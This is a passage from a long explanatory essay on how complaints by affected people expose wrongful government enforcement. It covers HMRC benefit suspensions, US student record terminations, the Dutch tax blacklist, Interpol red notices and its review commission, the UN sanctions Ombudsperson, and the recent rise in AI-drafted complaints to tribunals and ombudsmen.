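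The government said it had checked the matches and found 23 false ones, which would be about 0.4% of the 6,400 names. But it checked only whether each student was the person in the police database, not whether the police record was a legal reason for termination. White found that many of the students had some contact with the police but no conviction serious enough for them to lose their status. According to the complaint in a Michigan case listed by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, none of the students had ever been charged with a crime in the United States.

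### Dozens of judges at once

Patel's lawyer told Reyes that he represented about 125 students and that the government had not warned any of them. Some found out from their universities. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's papers for *Ahmed v. Noem*, for example, include an email from a university official to the student.

Students began to sue almost immediately. *Visa and immigration policy*, published by the American Institute of Physics, says that they and their supporters filed dozens of lawsuits, and that by late April many judges had issued temporary orders to restore records. On 25 April the government reversed its policy nationwide, which also helped many students who had not sued.

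Some judges did not think the agency's reversal settled the matter. The US District Court for the Southern District of West Virginia had ordered the restoration of one student's record on 23 April. After the reversal, it held another hearing on 8 May and granted a longer-lasting injunction. The injunction was sensible because the agency could change its policy again more easily than it could disobey a court order.

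The government issued a new policy on terminations on 26 April, one day after its reversal. According to AIP, opponents argue that the government is using this policy to try to widen the legal grounds for terminating a record without following the formal procedure for changing regulations. The mass terminations have not resumed. But the State Department says it revoked 8,000 student visas in 2025, most of them after encounters with the police, and it has not revealed whether it still relies on simple matches with the police database.

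### Why did these alarms work?

Both groups had a lot to lose by staying silent. A parent with a six-year-old could lose about £14,000 over the next ten years if HMRC stopped her benefit for good, and a student could lose a degree. In the complaint condition, *S* was therefore large enough to justify a long form or a lawyer's fee. A driver who thinks her $60 penalty is wrong can pay it and forget about it, but a mother who ignored HMRC's letter would lose her benefit.

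The families could also easily identify the mistake. A mother in Belfast who reads that she may have emigrated knows this is wrong, and HMRC could often confirm it from its own records. The students had a harder task because whether a dismissed speeding case justified a termination was a legal question. They needed lawyers, while most of the families could get their money back without one.

Complaints probably had more effect because many victims were near one another. HMRC opened enquiries into 826 claimants in Northern Ireland and eventually confirmed 744 (90%) as eligible, compared with about 60% elsewhere. They were fewer than 4% of the total, but many shared the same simple explanation, which a local journalist or MP could recognise after a few cases. Students were concentrated in universities, where one official might see several terminated records in a morning. Wrongly penalised drivers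 rarely have anyone who sees several of their cases.

Robodebt also involved large debts, a sudden burst of letters and early press coverage, yet it lasted a long time. Those factors are evidently not enough for complaints to change a programme quickly.

The courts explain part of the difference. Robodebt's early victims went to a tribunal whose rulings did not bind the department in later cases, and Dutch parents faced a single highest court that had already decided against them. The American students sued in many federal districts at once. No district judge had to follow another's ruling, and each could give the government a deadline of a few days. To keep the programme going, the government would have had to win the same argument in court after court.

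This does not explain the British case, where HMRC changed course without a court order. The Treasury Committee may have had some influence, since it was asking questions by mid-October. But HMRC restored the employment check almost three weeks before the press reported the committee's harshest criticism, so the calls and early news reports probably mattered more.

A simpler explanation is that HMRC could admit the mistake without giving up the programme. It had used the employment check before, and restoring it removed many innocent people from the enquiries while leaving most of the guilty ones. The American government also kept its broader aim, since it could still revoke visas after restoring the records. The Australian government could not have admitted its mistake and kept its programme, because most of the money it hoped to recover depended on the unlawful calculation. Agencies probably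 listen sooner to complaints about how they do something than to complaints about whether they can do it at all.

### What the families and students did not get back

HMRC backdated the payments it restored, but could not tell the auditors how long families had waited on average. Many waited only a few weeks. By mid-November HMRC had completed 76% of the enquiries in which it eventually found the claimant eligible. About 7% of these enquiries were still open at the end of December, roughly two months or more after HMRC had suspended the payments. HMRC also initially ruled some eligible claimants ineligible.

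A backdated payment does not cover an overdraft charge or compensate for weeks of worry. HMRC offered compensation to people who could show financial loss or distress, and by April 2026 it had paid £3,200 to 51 people, or about £63 each. They were one in every 280 eligible claimants. HMRC takes the low figure as a sign that few were badly affected. It could equally mean that, once they had their money back, few were willing to make a second complaint and fill in another HMRC form.

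In America, Reyes pointed out that thousands of people had to pay lawyers because officials had rushed, when a letter to each student beforehand could have spared them the expense. Restoring a SEVIS record does not refund those fees or revive a visa that the State Department has revoked. A student who had obeyed the apparent instruction to leave would still have needed a valid visa to return.

### Two fast cases and two slow ones

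These cases suggest that complaints work quickly when victims have a lot to lose, suffer at the same time, can find one another, have access to lawyers or journalists, can reach an overseer with real power, and ask for something the agency can realistically concede. If each of these six conditions is either present or absent, there are 64 possible combinations. The British, American, Australian and Dutch cases cover at most four of them, which is too few to show which conditions are necessary.

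The two fast cases are also a biased sample, since they became well known partly because the alarms worked. A programme that wrongly cut off 1,000 people a year without attracting attention would not appear in a comparison like this one. HMRC's pilot was nearly such a programme, and we know about its 1,411 eligible claimants mainly because the larger scheme went wrong and the auditors looked back at the pilot.

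The pilot is a more useful comparison than another famous scandal because it involved the same agency and benefit, and almost the same method. Its victims lost the same weekly payment and could prove their residence just as easily, but there were far fewer of them and their cases were spread over ten months. This supports the idea that numbers and timing matter, though HMRC's longer form and the missing employment check could also explain why the second group protested more. A proper test would list new enforcement programmes before anyone knew their outcomes, then record how many people each one harmed and how long it took to stop.

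## What happens when people do not know that they have been acted upon?

The British families could protest quickly because HMRC wrote to each of them. Nobody warned the American students, but some heard from their universities within days. In other enforcement cases, nobody notifies the people affected, and they may live with the consequences for years without learning that a decision was made about them.

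People who aren't told that they have been acted upon find it harder to recognize an injury or blame anyone for it, and those who do both still need somewhere to complain. Suppose a government secretly and wrongly flags 100,000 people as suspects. If one in five of them notices that something is wrong, one in twenty of those traces it to the flag, and half of those find a body that will hear them, 500 people can complain. Higher stakes may make those 500 more willing to complain, but they don't enable the other 99,500 to do so.

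### A quarter of a million suspects

The Dutch tax administration kept a list of possible fraudsters called the *Fraude Signalering Voorziening* (FSV). An anonymous tip from an angry neighbour or a jealous former partner could be enough to put someone on it, and nobody could get off it, according to NL Times' *Dutch tax authorities seriously violated GDPR privacy law with blacklist*. DutchNews.nl (2022) reports that 270,000 people were listed. Some were parents affected by the childcare benefit recoveries, but the list also covered other tax and benefit matters.

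Officials used the list when they assessed tax returns, as the lawyers van Aar and van der Bruggen explain. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2021), found that officials who investigated a suspicion usually did not record the result in the FSV. Someone whose tax return turned out to be correct could therefore remain a suspect, and the next official to look her up would not know that a colleague had cleared her.

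A label like this can do harm even if every decision that follows from it is correct. Suppose one tax return in ten contains a mistake, and officials check every return from people on the list but only 2% of the others. Over six years, a listed person has a 47% chance that officials will find a mistake and demand more tax. An equally careful neighbour who is not on the list has a chance of about 1%. The listed person can appeal against each demand, but she will lose because she did make the mistake. Her grievance is that officials checked her fifty times as often as her neighbour. She would have to see both files to know this, so she probably thinks she was unlucky.

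The newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws, which also pursued the childcare benefit story, eventually revealed the list. In its *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2022), the data protection authority fined the finance minister €3.7 million for unlawful use of personal data between November 2013 and February 2020. The fine equalled about €14 for each person listed, but none of it was compensation. The breaches included inaccurate data, weak security and keeping data for too long, according to the European Data Protection Board's summary, *Tax Administration fined for fraud 'black list'* (2022). An ordinary taxpayer could hardly have discovered these breaches from her own tax bill.

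### Which treaties can rely on victims?

Dutch taxpayers at least had journalists, a regulator and a parliament that could act once the secret was out. International officials have no electorate or legislature directly above them, and the states that agree on the rules are also the ones that break them. In *Information Systems in Treaty Regimes* (2002), the political scientist Xinyuan Dai asks how anyone finds out about breaches. Dai borrows McCubbins and Schwartz's idea of the fire alarm and works out when the victims of a broken treaty can serve as one.

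Her answer depends on whether victims can easily tell that they have been harmed and by whom, and on whether their own governments want to protect them. An exporter shut out of a foreign market loses sales, knows which country changed its rules, and can usually persuade its government to object. A fishing crew can see that its catch has fallen but not which country's boats took too many fish. A prisoner beaten by his own country's police knows who did it, but his government has a strong reason to hide it.

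| | Victims can easily see the harm and its source | Victims cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Their governments want to protect them | Victims find breaches and governments complain, as in trade | The treaty's own staff inspect, as with nuclear weapons |
| Their governments do not | Victims find breaches and campaign groups publicise them, as in human rights | Campaign groups do both, as in many environmental treaties |

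Dai's best examples are campaign groups that do what governments will not. In 1980 Japan sent its first human rights report to a UN committee, which found it vague. Before Japan's second report in 1987, twelve Japanese groups obtained copies and published their own reports.

Dai counts victims as able to monitor easily if they can discover a breach without much effort. Reporting the breach may still be dangerous, since a prisoner who complains about his guards may attract more abuse. She also accepts that an international body has less power over its member states than Congress has over an agency. Her theory is therefore better at predicting who will raise the alarm than whether anyone will respond.

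### From a police bureau to a border

Interpol, through which the police of 196 countries exchange information, is a hard case for any system that relies on victims. A red notice is a request to police worldwide to find someone and provisionally arrest him, usually so that the requesting country can seek his extradition. That country's Interpol bureau submits the request, Interpol's staff in Lyon review it, and Interpol circulates it to all its members. A diffusion is a similar request that the bureau sends only to countries it chooses.

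Much of the enforcement happens when a border guard looks up a passport. According to The Standard's *Beyond geopolitical divides* (2026), national police searched Interpol's databases 9 billion times last year, which is about 285 searches a second. A match can lead to an arrest, although each country decides what legal force a red notice has.

About 86,000 red notices are in circulation, and Interpol publishes fewer than 10% of them, according to Disclose's *Revelations on the misuse of Interpol by the world's most repressive regimes*. Many people learn at an airport that they are wanted. Interpol's constitution forbids it to intervene in political, military, religious or racial matters, but a task force of 45 people must apply that rule to more than 10,000 new red notices a year, according to Red Notice Monitor. That is about one notice per person per working day, not counting diffusions.

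Idris Hasan, a Uyghur from China, learned of the Chinese red notice against him at Casablanca airport in July 2021. Interpol withdrew the notice the following month, apparently after receiving new information. Hasan told Tatlow (2026), in *Interpol meets in Hong Kong as regimes weaponize its powerful 'notices'*, that Morocco still held him for 43 months. Interpol, as the overseer, corrected its mistake about as quickly as could be expected, but Moroccan police had already acted on it.

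### How to ask for one's own file

Anyone who suspects that Interpol holds data on them can write to the Commission for the Control of Interpol's Files (CCF). Its seven members are independent of Interpol's management, but member countries nominate and elect them (INTERPOL, 2026), and those are the same countries that the CCF checks.

An applicant can ask the CCF whether Interpol has a file on him, and it should answer within four months of accepting the request. He can also ask it to delete the file, which should take no more than nine months. According to the European Criminal Bar Association's *Safeguarding INTERPOL's Systems* (2026), the CCF then asks the country that issued the notice what it may disclose to the applicant, and usually gives him a basic summary of the accusation. Next, it puts questions to that country. Before deciding, the CCF often invites the applicant to make final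 comments within 30 days, but it doesn't show him the country's answers, even when the country has no objection. He first sees a summary of them in the decision.

If the country gives the CCF false information, the applicant can only ask the CCF to reconsider after it has decided. The ECBA contrasts this with the UN Human Rights Committee, which forwards each side's arguments to the other before it reaches a view. The CCF also often misses its deadlines, and a country that benefits from delay can answer slowly while the notice stays in force.

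The CCF's chair and vice-chair told Interpol's General Assembly in November 2025 that it cannot decide whether an applicant is guilty or whether either side's facts are true (*Speech by CCF Chairperson Teresa McHenry and Vice-Chairperson Mohamed Kamara*). It decides only whether the data comply with Interpol's rules. This probably helps states that lie carefully. Igor Pestrikov, a Russian businessman living in France, had a diffusion against him deleted in 2024 after the CCF called Russia's information "formulaic" and the case mostly political. If Russia had supplied a detailed and plausible account of an ordinary fraud, he might well have lost.

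### Three hundred removals

Red Notice Law Journal (2026) reports that the CCF accepted a record 2,586 requests in 2024, up from 975 in 2017. It also closed a record 2,717 but still had a large backlog, and McHenry expected delays to worsen in 2025 before new staff and software reduced them. Applicants have had to use an online portal since March 2026.

In about 60% of its decisions on deletion in 2024, the CCF found that the data broke Interpol's rules. This rate includes easy cases, such as those where a country never answered. The full commission decided the harder cases at its sessions and found the data compliant in 65% of them.

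According to Disclose, at least 322 people had their files removed after complaining that year. If they make up the 60%, the CCF decided only about 540 deletion requests, or one for every 160 red notices in circulation. This ratio is rough because some requests concerned diffusions, but it is similar to the rate at which YouTube uploaders dispute copyright claims, even though people named in a red notice risk prison. Many of them are presumably real fugitives with no good case, but others do not know about the notice because they have not yet been stopped at an airport.

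Interpol's task force, which doesn't wait for complaints, identified 2,462 red notices and diffusions that broke the rules in 2024, nearly eight times as many as the CCF removed. The two counts aren't directly comparable, because the task force sees every request and blocks some before they can harm anyone. In the first four months of 2024, Interpol blocked fourteen Russian requests, seven of them against judges and the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court. Still, the gap suggests that Interpol would miss most of the abuse it now catches if it relied on complaints alone.

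The CCF's figures for Russia show how misleading an overturn rate can be. Russia had 4,817 red notices and 5,240 diffusions in circulation in September 2024, more than any other country, according to Disclose's *How Moscow tracks down its opponents thanks to Interpol*. It also drew the most complaints. Yet the CCF found against Russia in close to half of 194 cases in 2024, below the 60% average for all countries. Other countries may have lost more often partly because they didn't reply to the CCF's letters. A government that abuses the system but replies could therefore look better than one that is merely disorganised.

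False alarms are a problem too. Interpol lets asylum seekers ask it to block a red notice while a country considers their claim. Disclose's *Moldovan affair* describes an alleged scheme in which corrupt officials supplied Moldovan asylum papers to wanted people, some of whom had never been to Moldova. Interpol blocked at least 28 red notices in connection with the affair. French prosecutors are pursuing a former chair of the CCF, who is presumed innocent. The CCF's own staff helped uncover the scheme when they noticed the same consulting firm behind several applications, a pattern that was not visible in any single file.

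### The complaints that never arrive

Dai's two questions explain much about which complaints reach the CCF. A man arrested on a red notice knows that he has been harmed and usually learns which country asked for him, so he is a cheap monitor in Dai's sense. But if his own government requested the notice, that government won't complain for him, and he depends on lawyers and campaign groups, like other victims of human rights abuses. Those who cannot afford a lawyer are less likely to appear in the figures.

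States can be quick to complain when their interests match those of the target. Peters & Peters' *Argentina seeks INTERPOL action linked to Falklands Sea Lion project* reports that British officials wrote to Interpol to argue that any Argentine requests connected with the project would be politically motivated. They apparently did so before anyone was arrested, whereas Hasan had no government to write on his behalf.

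People also complain less when they cannot see where the harm came from. Red Notice Monitor mentions visa refusals with no explanation, and banks that close accounts and vaguely blame "compliance". A customer who knows only that her bank has closed her account will complain to the bank rather than to Interpol. Such cases may become more common, since Interpol's members voted on 30 November 2026 to make the Silver Notice permanent. This notice asks police to trace a suspect's assets, and in the pilot they traced criminal wealth this way and recovered roughly $40 million. But Ben Keith, a lawyer who specialises in Interpol cases, told Tatlow that it receives fewer checks than a red notice and could lead banks to freeze accounts.

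In August 2024 Albanian or Greek police stopped Veronika Tsepkalo, a Belarusian opposition figure, as she drove between the two countries. Belarus had reported her car to Interpol as stolen. Almost two months after the trick came to light, Interpol removed 83 Belarusian vehicles from its database. Her conspicuous arrest exposed a method that Belarus may have used against other drivers, who would have had little reason to check whether their cars were listed as stolen.

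Some targets experience nothing that would alert them. In 2023 Russia's bureau used Interpol's messaging system to ask German and Armenian police for information about Armen Aramyan, without mentioning that he was an exiled journalist. Aramyan learned about the messages from BBC reporters, who knew only because of a leak that Amnesty International attributes to a whistleblower. In Dai's table, the messages belong in the cell where victims cannot detect the breach and their state will not help. Campaign groups are supposed to find such breaches, but they can't read police messages either.

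### A list with names on it

The UN Security Council is more open about the people it links to Islamic State (ISIL) or al-Qaida. A committee of the Council's fifteen members decides whom to list, and every country must then freeze that person's assets, refuse him entry and deny him arms. The committee announces each addition by name, as in the UN Security Council's *Security Council ISIL (Da'esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Adds One Entry* (2026). A listed person can therefore find out what was done to him and who did it, which makes him a much better monitor than the subject of a secret notice.

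At first, a person on the UN Security Council's sanctions list had no independent body to complain to. Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman listed in 2001, went to the European courts after the EU froze his assets. In 2008 the European Court of Justice annulled the freeze as it applied to him, because the EU had neither told him the evidence against him nor given him a real chance to contest it. The following year, a Canadian federal judge compared another listed man, Abousfian Abdelrazik, to Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*. Neither court could remove a name from the UN's list, but European governments now had to choose between obeying the Security Council and obeying their own judges.

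The Security Council created the Office of the Ombudsperson in December 2009. The Ombudsperson questions governments, interviews the petitioner, does her own research and reports to the committee. Since 2011, her recommendation to remove a name has taken effect after 60 days unless all the committee's members agree to keep the name on the list or one of them refers the matter to the full Security Council. She has no power to investigate listings that nobody has challenged, and she covers only this list, not the UN's other sanctions lists.

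The office had accepted 111 petitions by September 2024, or seven or eight a year (Office of the Ombudsperson, 2024). It received none in the last six months of that period. Most completed petitions have ended in removal, including Kadi's in 2012, and the committee removed another name after an Ombudsperson's report in June 2025. The Ombudsperson asks whether there is good reason to list the person now, so these removals do not show that most of the listings were mistakes. Someone who left al-Qaida ten years ago may succeed even if the committee was right to list him.

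Interpol has a similar reason to take complaints seriously. When its General Assembly adopted the CCF's present statute in 2016, the CCF's chair warned that national courts might question Interpol's immunity from lawsuits if people had no effective remedy. In both organisations, judges partly replace the missing electorate, but they too need somebody to bring a case.

### What is secrecy good for?

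Police have good reasons to keep some notices secret. If Interpol told a murderer that 196 countries were looking for him, he would avoid airports. A tax authority that warned every suspected fraudster would give the guilty ones time to destroy records, and explaining its suspicions would teach others how to avoid suspicion.

The European Court of Justice accepted this argument in Kadi's case. It agreed that the EU could freeze his money without warning, since he might otherwise have moved it, but held that the EU had to give him its reasons at the time or as soon as possible afterwards. This rule preserves surprise and delays the alarm by only a few days or weeks. It would also have worked for the Dutch blacklist. Once an official had checked a tax return and found nothing wrong, telling the taxpayer that she was on the list would not have harmed any investigation, and she could have asked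 why her name was still there.

A red notice is a harder case because secrecy may be useful until the arrest, which can be years away. If Interpol waits until then to tell the target, an innocent person has no chance to complain until he is in a cell. Secrecy is less useful against the many fugitives who already know they are wanted, but Interpol may be unable to tell them from the rest. Someone other than the target therefore has to look for mistakes before the arrest, for example by checking a random sample of notices that nobody has contested.

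Other secrets are harder to defend. The CCF gains nothing obvious by withholding answers that the country concerned is willing to disclose. Interpol also refuses to say how many red notices each country issues or, in most cases, which countries it has restricted for abuse. A spokesperson told Tatlow that Interpol's data rules forbid it to share figures for individual countries, and that naming the restricted ones could damage police cooperation. Naming some countries might do so, but publishing the number of notices Russia issued last year would not help any fugitive escape.

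Such figures would be particularly useful to legislators in the countries that make the arrests, who can oversee their own police but not Interpol. Keith and his colleague Rhys Davies want countries to require a domestic legal basis for any arrest or travel restriction that Interpol's data trigger. An arrested person could then challenge his detention in a local court, which can release him, while the CCF considers the notice.

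## Can software sound the alarms, and who would answer them?

A driver who knows that an agency has wrongly penalised her can now photograph the notice and have a chatbot write her appeal. When an appeal took her two hours, an even chance of recovering $60 did not justify the effort. If the chatbot cuts the work to three minutes, the appeal takes $1 worth of her time and is worth making. It is also worth making for a speeding driver who has only a 2% chance of escaping the same penalty, because he can expect to gain $1.20.

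If people appealed all 10 million of the invented agency's penalties, and each appeal took a clerk ten minutes to decide, the agency would need about 1,000 clerks. Several real complaint bodies have received far more complaints since chatbots became popular, and some attribute the increase to chatbots, though these increases are much smaller than the one in this example.

### Parking tickets and the robot lawyer

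Software wrote complaints before chatbots could. In 2015 Joshua Browder, then a student, launched DoNotPay, which asked motorists a few questions and turned their answers into a parking appeal. In 2016 Browder said it had overturned 160,000 of the 250,000 tickets it had contested in London and New York, or 64%. That figure comes from the company and doesn't show how many of those motorists would have won with their own letters. The method suited parking tickets because there are few grounds for appeal and motorists usually know which one applies.

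DoNotPay later offered many other legal documents and advertised itself as "the world's first robot lawyer". In September 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission accused it of deceiving customers, alleging that it had never tested whether its service was as good as a lawyer's. The commission's final order in 2025 required DoNotPay to pay $193,000, notify past subscribers, and stop claiming that its service performs like a lawyer unless it has evidence. The order does not stop anyone from automating parking appeals. A motorist soon finds out whether her appeal has worked, but someone with a more complicated case may not be able to tell a good legal argument from a bad one, whether it comes from DoNotPay or a chatbot.

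### Is AI behind Australia's dismissal claims?

The best-documented increase is at Australia's national workplace tribunal, the Fair Work Commission. Most complaints there are against employers rather than officials, but like any overseer, the tribunal must work out which complaints are sound. Its *Changes to processes, systems and information* (2026) reports 44,039 applications in the ten months to April 2026, about a fifth more per month than in the previous financial year, when it received a record 44,075.

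The Commission's president argues that AI is the main cause. *Exposure draft of the Commission's Guidance Note* (Hatcher, 2026) reports that dismissal claims used to follow the state of the labour market but stopped doing so around the time chatbots became popular, and that many applications now contain AI-generated language. This is reasonable evidence, but other things changed in those years too. For example, more applicants now represent themselves, which could be a result of AI or a separate trend.

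The Commission also had researchers survey applicants, and about 40% said they had used AI to prepare or manage their case (Corrs Chambers Westgarth, *AI-assisted Fair Work Commission Claims*, 2026). Commission members thought the true figure was closer to 50% (Shannon and Rothfield, *Drowning in dismissal claims*, 2026).

These figures limit how much of the growth AI can explain. Among dismissal cases, the fastest growth has been in general protections claims, in which a worker says she was dismissed for a forbidden reason, such as making a complaint. For every 100 of these claims in 2022, there are now 223. If 40% of applicants use AI, they account for 89 of the 223 claims. AI could then explain at most 72% of the increase of 123, and only if none of its users would have claimed without it. If half of applicants use it, the maximum is about 90%. Hatcher may well be right about the main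 cause, but the survey doesn't rule out others.

Unfair dismissal claims grew by only 40% over the same period, possibly because workers must have been in their jobs for a minimum time before they can make one. Hatcher said in a speech reported in iTnews' *Fair Work Commission bogged down by AI filings* that AI can embellish a general protections claim for someone who has not worked long enough. In the same speech, he called it a "win in terms of access to justice" that a dismissed worker can learn within minutes that the Commission exists and that she has 21 days to apply.

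The quality of the claims depends heavily on the user. Corrs Chambers Westgarth describe two decisions from August 2026. In one, Baker, a casual academic, used paid AI tools to research the law and predict his university's arguments, and won the right to a part-time job. He said he first learned from an AI tool that he could bring a claim, so chatbots can help people recognise a grievance as well as write about it. In the other, Khan claimed that the supermarket chain Aldi had unfairly dismissed him. The Commission warned him twice that he was unlikely to win on his own evidence, but he kept filing AI-written submissions that addressed the wrong legal question. It ordered him to pay $1,230 towards Aldi's costs, much less than Aldi had spent.

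### What do British complaint bodies blame?

British bodies disagree about the cause. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms, had planned for 199,000 new complaints in 2026–27, after about 210,000 the year before, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FOS final plans and budget for 2026/27* (2026). It now expects 228,600 that year and 273,100 the next. LBC's *Cost of living and AI behind rising complaints, says financial ombudsman* reports that the service names AI and the cost of living as causes.

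In October 2025, the casework director of the Public Services Ombudsman for Wales linked a surge in cases to AI, according to Haines in *Watchdog ‘stretched to limit’ amid deluge of complaints*. But when the ombudsman announced a further 27% rise the next year, it blamed pressure on public services and did not mention AI. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *What are people complaining about?* does not mention AI either, and treats a 33% rise in complaints about English councils as a sign that services are failing. Lewis, in *Social services see increase in complaints written by AI*, reports that formal second-stage complaints about social services rose from four to 20 at the Welsh council of Rhondda Cynon Taf, and that the council thinks AI contributed.

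| Body | Complaints, 2024–25 | Complaints, 2025–26 | Cause it gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair Work Commission, Australia | 44,075 | 44,039 in ten months | Mainly AI |
| Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman, England | About 20,800 | 27,625 | Failing services |
| Public Services Ombudsman for Wales | About 3,500 | 4,507 | Pressure on services, and AI according to one of its directors |
| Rhondda Cynon Taf, second stage | 4 | 20 | Partly AI |

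Both explanations could be true. Worse services give more people a grievance, and chatbots make it easier to act on one. The English figures suggest that AI is not the only cause. It should have made all complaints easier to write, but complaints about benefits and tax rose by 65%, while those about adult social care rose by only 23%. Not every office has seen a surge. Transport for London received 4,769 requests for information in 2025–26, only 5% above its previous peak.

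The evidence that complaints have become longer is more consistent. Deborah Evans, who runs an association of council lawyers, told the Guardian that a typical complaint to a council has grown from about two pages to about 20 (reported in Media Drum World's *AI clog*, 2026). Some of these complaints cite foreign or invented law. The Financial Ombudsman Service (2026) says professional representatives have sent it replies of about 200 pages to provisional decisions of six to eight pages. These representatives can take up to 30% of a customer's compensation.

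### A third more complaints, 1% more upheld

If chatbots bring in people with good cases, overseers should uphold more complaints. England's local government ombudsman upheld 3,707 in 2025–26, as Local Government Lawyer reports, up only slightly from 3,665 the year before, according to the ombudsman's *Ombudsman publishes Annual Report and Accounts 2024-25*. Detailed investigations fell slightly, from 4,441 to 4,335. The two reports may count cases somewhat differently, but the number upheld grew far less than the number of complaints, which rose 33%.

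One explanation is that the additional complaints were mostly weak. The ombudsman found 20% more cases in which the council had already dealt with the problem properly. Another explanation is that the ombudsman's investigators were already fully occupied. They decided 22,006 complaints while 27,625 arrived, so some good ones may still have been waiting.

The Welsh council's figures are small but support the more hopeful view. The council fully or partly upheld 14 of the 19 second-stage complaints for which it recorded an outcome. Even if all four of the previous year's complaints were justified, that is an increase of ten. If chatbots did prompt people to take their complaints further, most of those complaints were at least partly justified.

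The invented agency shows how both explanations can hold. In the earlier table, an overseer received 11,800 complaints, of which 2,000 (17%) were valid. Suppose chatbots now lead half of the 200,000 wrongly penalised drivers to complain, along with 5% of the 9.8 million others. The overseer then receives 590,000 complaints, of which 100,000 are valid, still 17%. If she can review only 11,800, she will again find about 2,000 wrong penalties. If each complaint takes twice as long to read, she will find about 1,000.

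So chatbots could multiply the number of valid complaints by fifty without producing any extra refunds. They may still make the system fairer. The Financial Ombudsman Service thinks AI can particularly help people who struggle to express themselves in writing or face a language barrier, and these people were among the least likely to complain before. But a place in a queue of 590,000 is worth much less than one in a queue of 11,800, and people with good cases who wrote their own short letters may now have to wait behind everyone else.

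### Drafting, grouping and checking

Software could write a complaint, search thousands of complaints for a common fault, or check every decision on citizens' behalf, including decisions they have no reason to suspect. These three tasks need different data.

| Task | Data it needs | Who usually has the data | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting a complaint | The notice and the person's own account | The person | Those she hasn't noticed |
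| Grouping complaints | All complaints, with the camera, office or rule behind each decision | The agency or overseer | Those nobody complains about |
| Checking every decision | The person's records, the agency's evidence and the rule it applied | Nobody has all of it | Those where the agency's evidence is itself wrong |

A drafting tool can make a letter longer and add legal citations, but it can't check whether a camera was faulty. The driver has to supply the facts. This may be why so many AI-written complaints are long without being more convincing.

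Grouping complaints by camera could make a large volume of them useful. Suppose the 590,000 complaints concern 5,000 cameras, an average of 118 each. If one camera has 1,000, the overseer can send an engineer to it before anyone has read the letters. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman's *Annual report 2025 to 2026* describes investment in analytical tools of this kind, to spot emerging patterns across its casework and identify systemic risks earlier, but gives no results yet. A union that compares its members' complaints sees only a small part of the pattern unless the agency releases the other complaints with names removed.

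Grouping complaints has two weaknesses. If the same faulty rule is applied everywhere, as it was in Robodebt, no single camera or office stands out. Chatbots can also create false patterns, because they may give the same bad legal argument to thousands of people who ask the same question. An overseer should therefore group complaints by the decision they concern rather than by how they are worded.

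Checking every decision is the most ambitious idea, because it could reach people who would never have noticed a mistake. The Fair Work Commission is developing something similar for its own staff, the Agreement Checklist Assistant, which will compare the clauses of workplace agreements with the relevant legal instruments and flag those that might leave workers worse off. Staff will review the flags, and a member of the Commission will still decide. For this, the Commission will require a machine-readable copy of each agreement.

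A similar tool for citizens would need access to far more than the letter they received. In the Robodebt example, a program that could read the shop worker's bank deposits and the department's calculation would have immediately detected that the department had averaged her pay. With only the letter demanding $5,720, it could have checked little except the addition. The Financial Ombudsman Service wants regulators to make financial firms explain how AI contributed to an outcome, and to clarify which records firms should keep when a customer's AI agent deals with a firm's chatbot. Government agencies would have to accept similar duties before software could check their decisions.

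### Who pays for the readers?

A complaint body can grow with its caseload only if somebody pays for it. The Housing Ombudsman (2026), which handles complaints about social landlords in England, has raised landlords' annual fee from £8.03 to £9.64, partly because complaints keep rising. It now aims to resolve 80% of cases within a year. Councils get no extra money when complaints increase. The Fair Work Commission has to cut its budget by about 11% although its workload has grown 75% in three years, according to QLS Proctor's *Fair Work Commission President reveals ‘perfect storm’ as AI, funding cuts hit* (2026).

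An overstretched body is likely to cut the inquiries nobody has asked for before it cuts casework, because each complainant is waiting for an answer. The Welsh ombudsman can investigate a problem without a complaint, and her office had completed 20 such investigations by March 2026. But she warned legislators in 2025 that a budget cut could put this work at risk. One investigation of a faulty rule can help people who never complained, so giving it up to handle more complaints would often be a mistake.

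Overseers can also try to discourage weak complaints. Since April 2025, professional representatives have had to pay the Financial Ombudsman Service £250 for every case beyond their first ten in a year. City AM's *Banks ombudsman complaints slump after Treasury overhaul* reports that complaints then fell from 68,400 in the last quarter of 2024 to 47,300 a year later. Some of that fall had other causes, such as fewer complaints about car loans. But representatives also withdrew or abandoned a smaller share of their cases, down from more than a third to 19%, according to the Financial Ombudsman Service. The fee seems to have deterred many weak complaints.

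A small deposit could do the same for individuals. In an earlier example, an innocent driver had an 80% chance of winning an appeal and a guilty one had a 10% chance, so an appeal was worth $48 to the innocent driver and $6 to the guilty one. If each had to pay a $10 deposit and got it back only by winning, the innocent driver would lose $2 on average and the guilty one $9. Only the innocent driver would then appeal, and unlike a long form, the deposit would waste nobody's time. But it would also keep out an innocent driver who did not have $10 to spare, or who wrongly thought her chances were poor.

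Other filters require people to disclose their use of AI or keep complaints short. Mondaq's *Fair Work Commission Releases New AI Guidance And Warns Against Blind Reliance* explains that, since October 2026, anyone who uses generative AI to prepare a document for the Commission has had to say so and check the document. The Commission can disregard documents that break these rules. Some British bodies are considering word limits and standard forms, according to TechRadar's *‘Everyone’s got a free lawyer’*. A short form that asks for the date, the camera and the mistake seems more useful than a declaration about AI, since a chatbot can write either a true or a false complaint. National Law Review's *Managing AI Complaints* warns that the use of AI does not mean a complaint lacks merit.

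Software can also help read complaints. The Fair Work Commission is considering an AI voice agent to sort telephone calls. It also has a pilot in which staff contact the parties within about 14 days, which has already settled many disputes early. The English ombudsman's *AI Strategy* lets software help staff but not make decisions. That limit is sensible because if software rejected complaints by itself, each rejection would be another automated decision that might be wrong, and someone else would have to hear the complaint about it. The Financial Ombudsman Service warns that the systems financial firms use to sort customers can filter out complex or unusual cases, which an overseer most needs to see.

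How much all this achieves depends on what the overseer can order. The Fair Work Commission has to deal with most dismissal claims one at a time because they involve thousands of employers. By contrast, an overseer of a single agency needs only a few good complaints about a camera if she can make the agency repair it and refund every driver it wrongly caught, but she has to read every complaint if she can only cancel penalties one at a time.

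### Closing the complaints office

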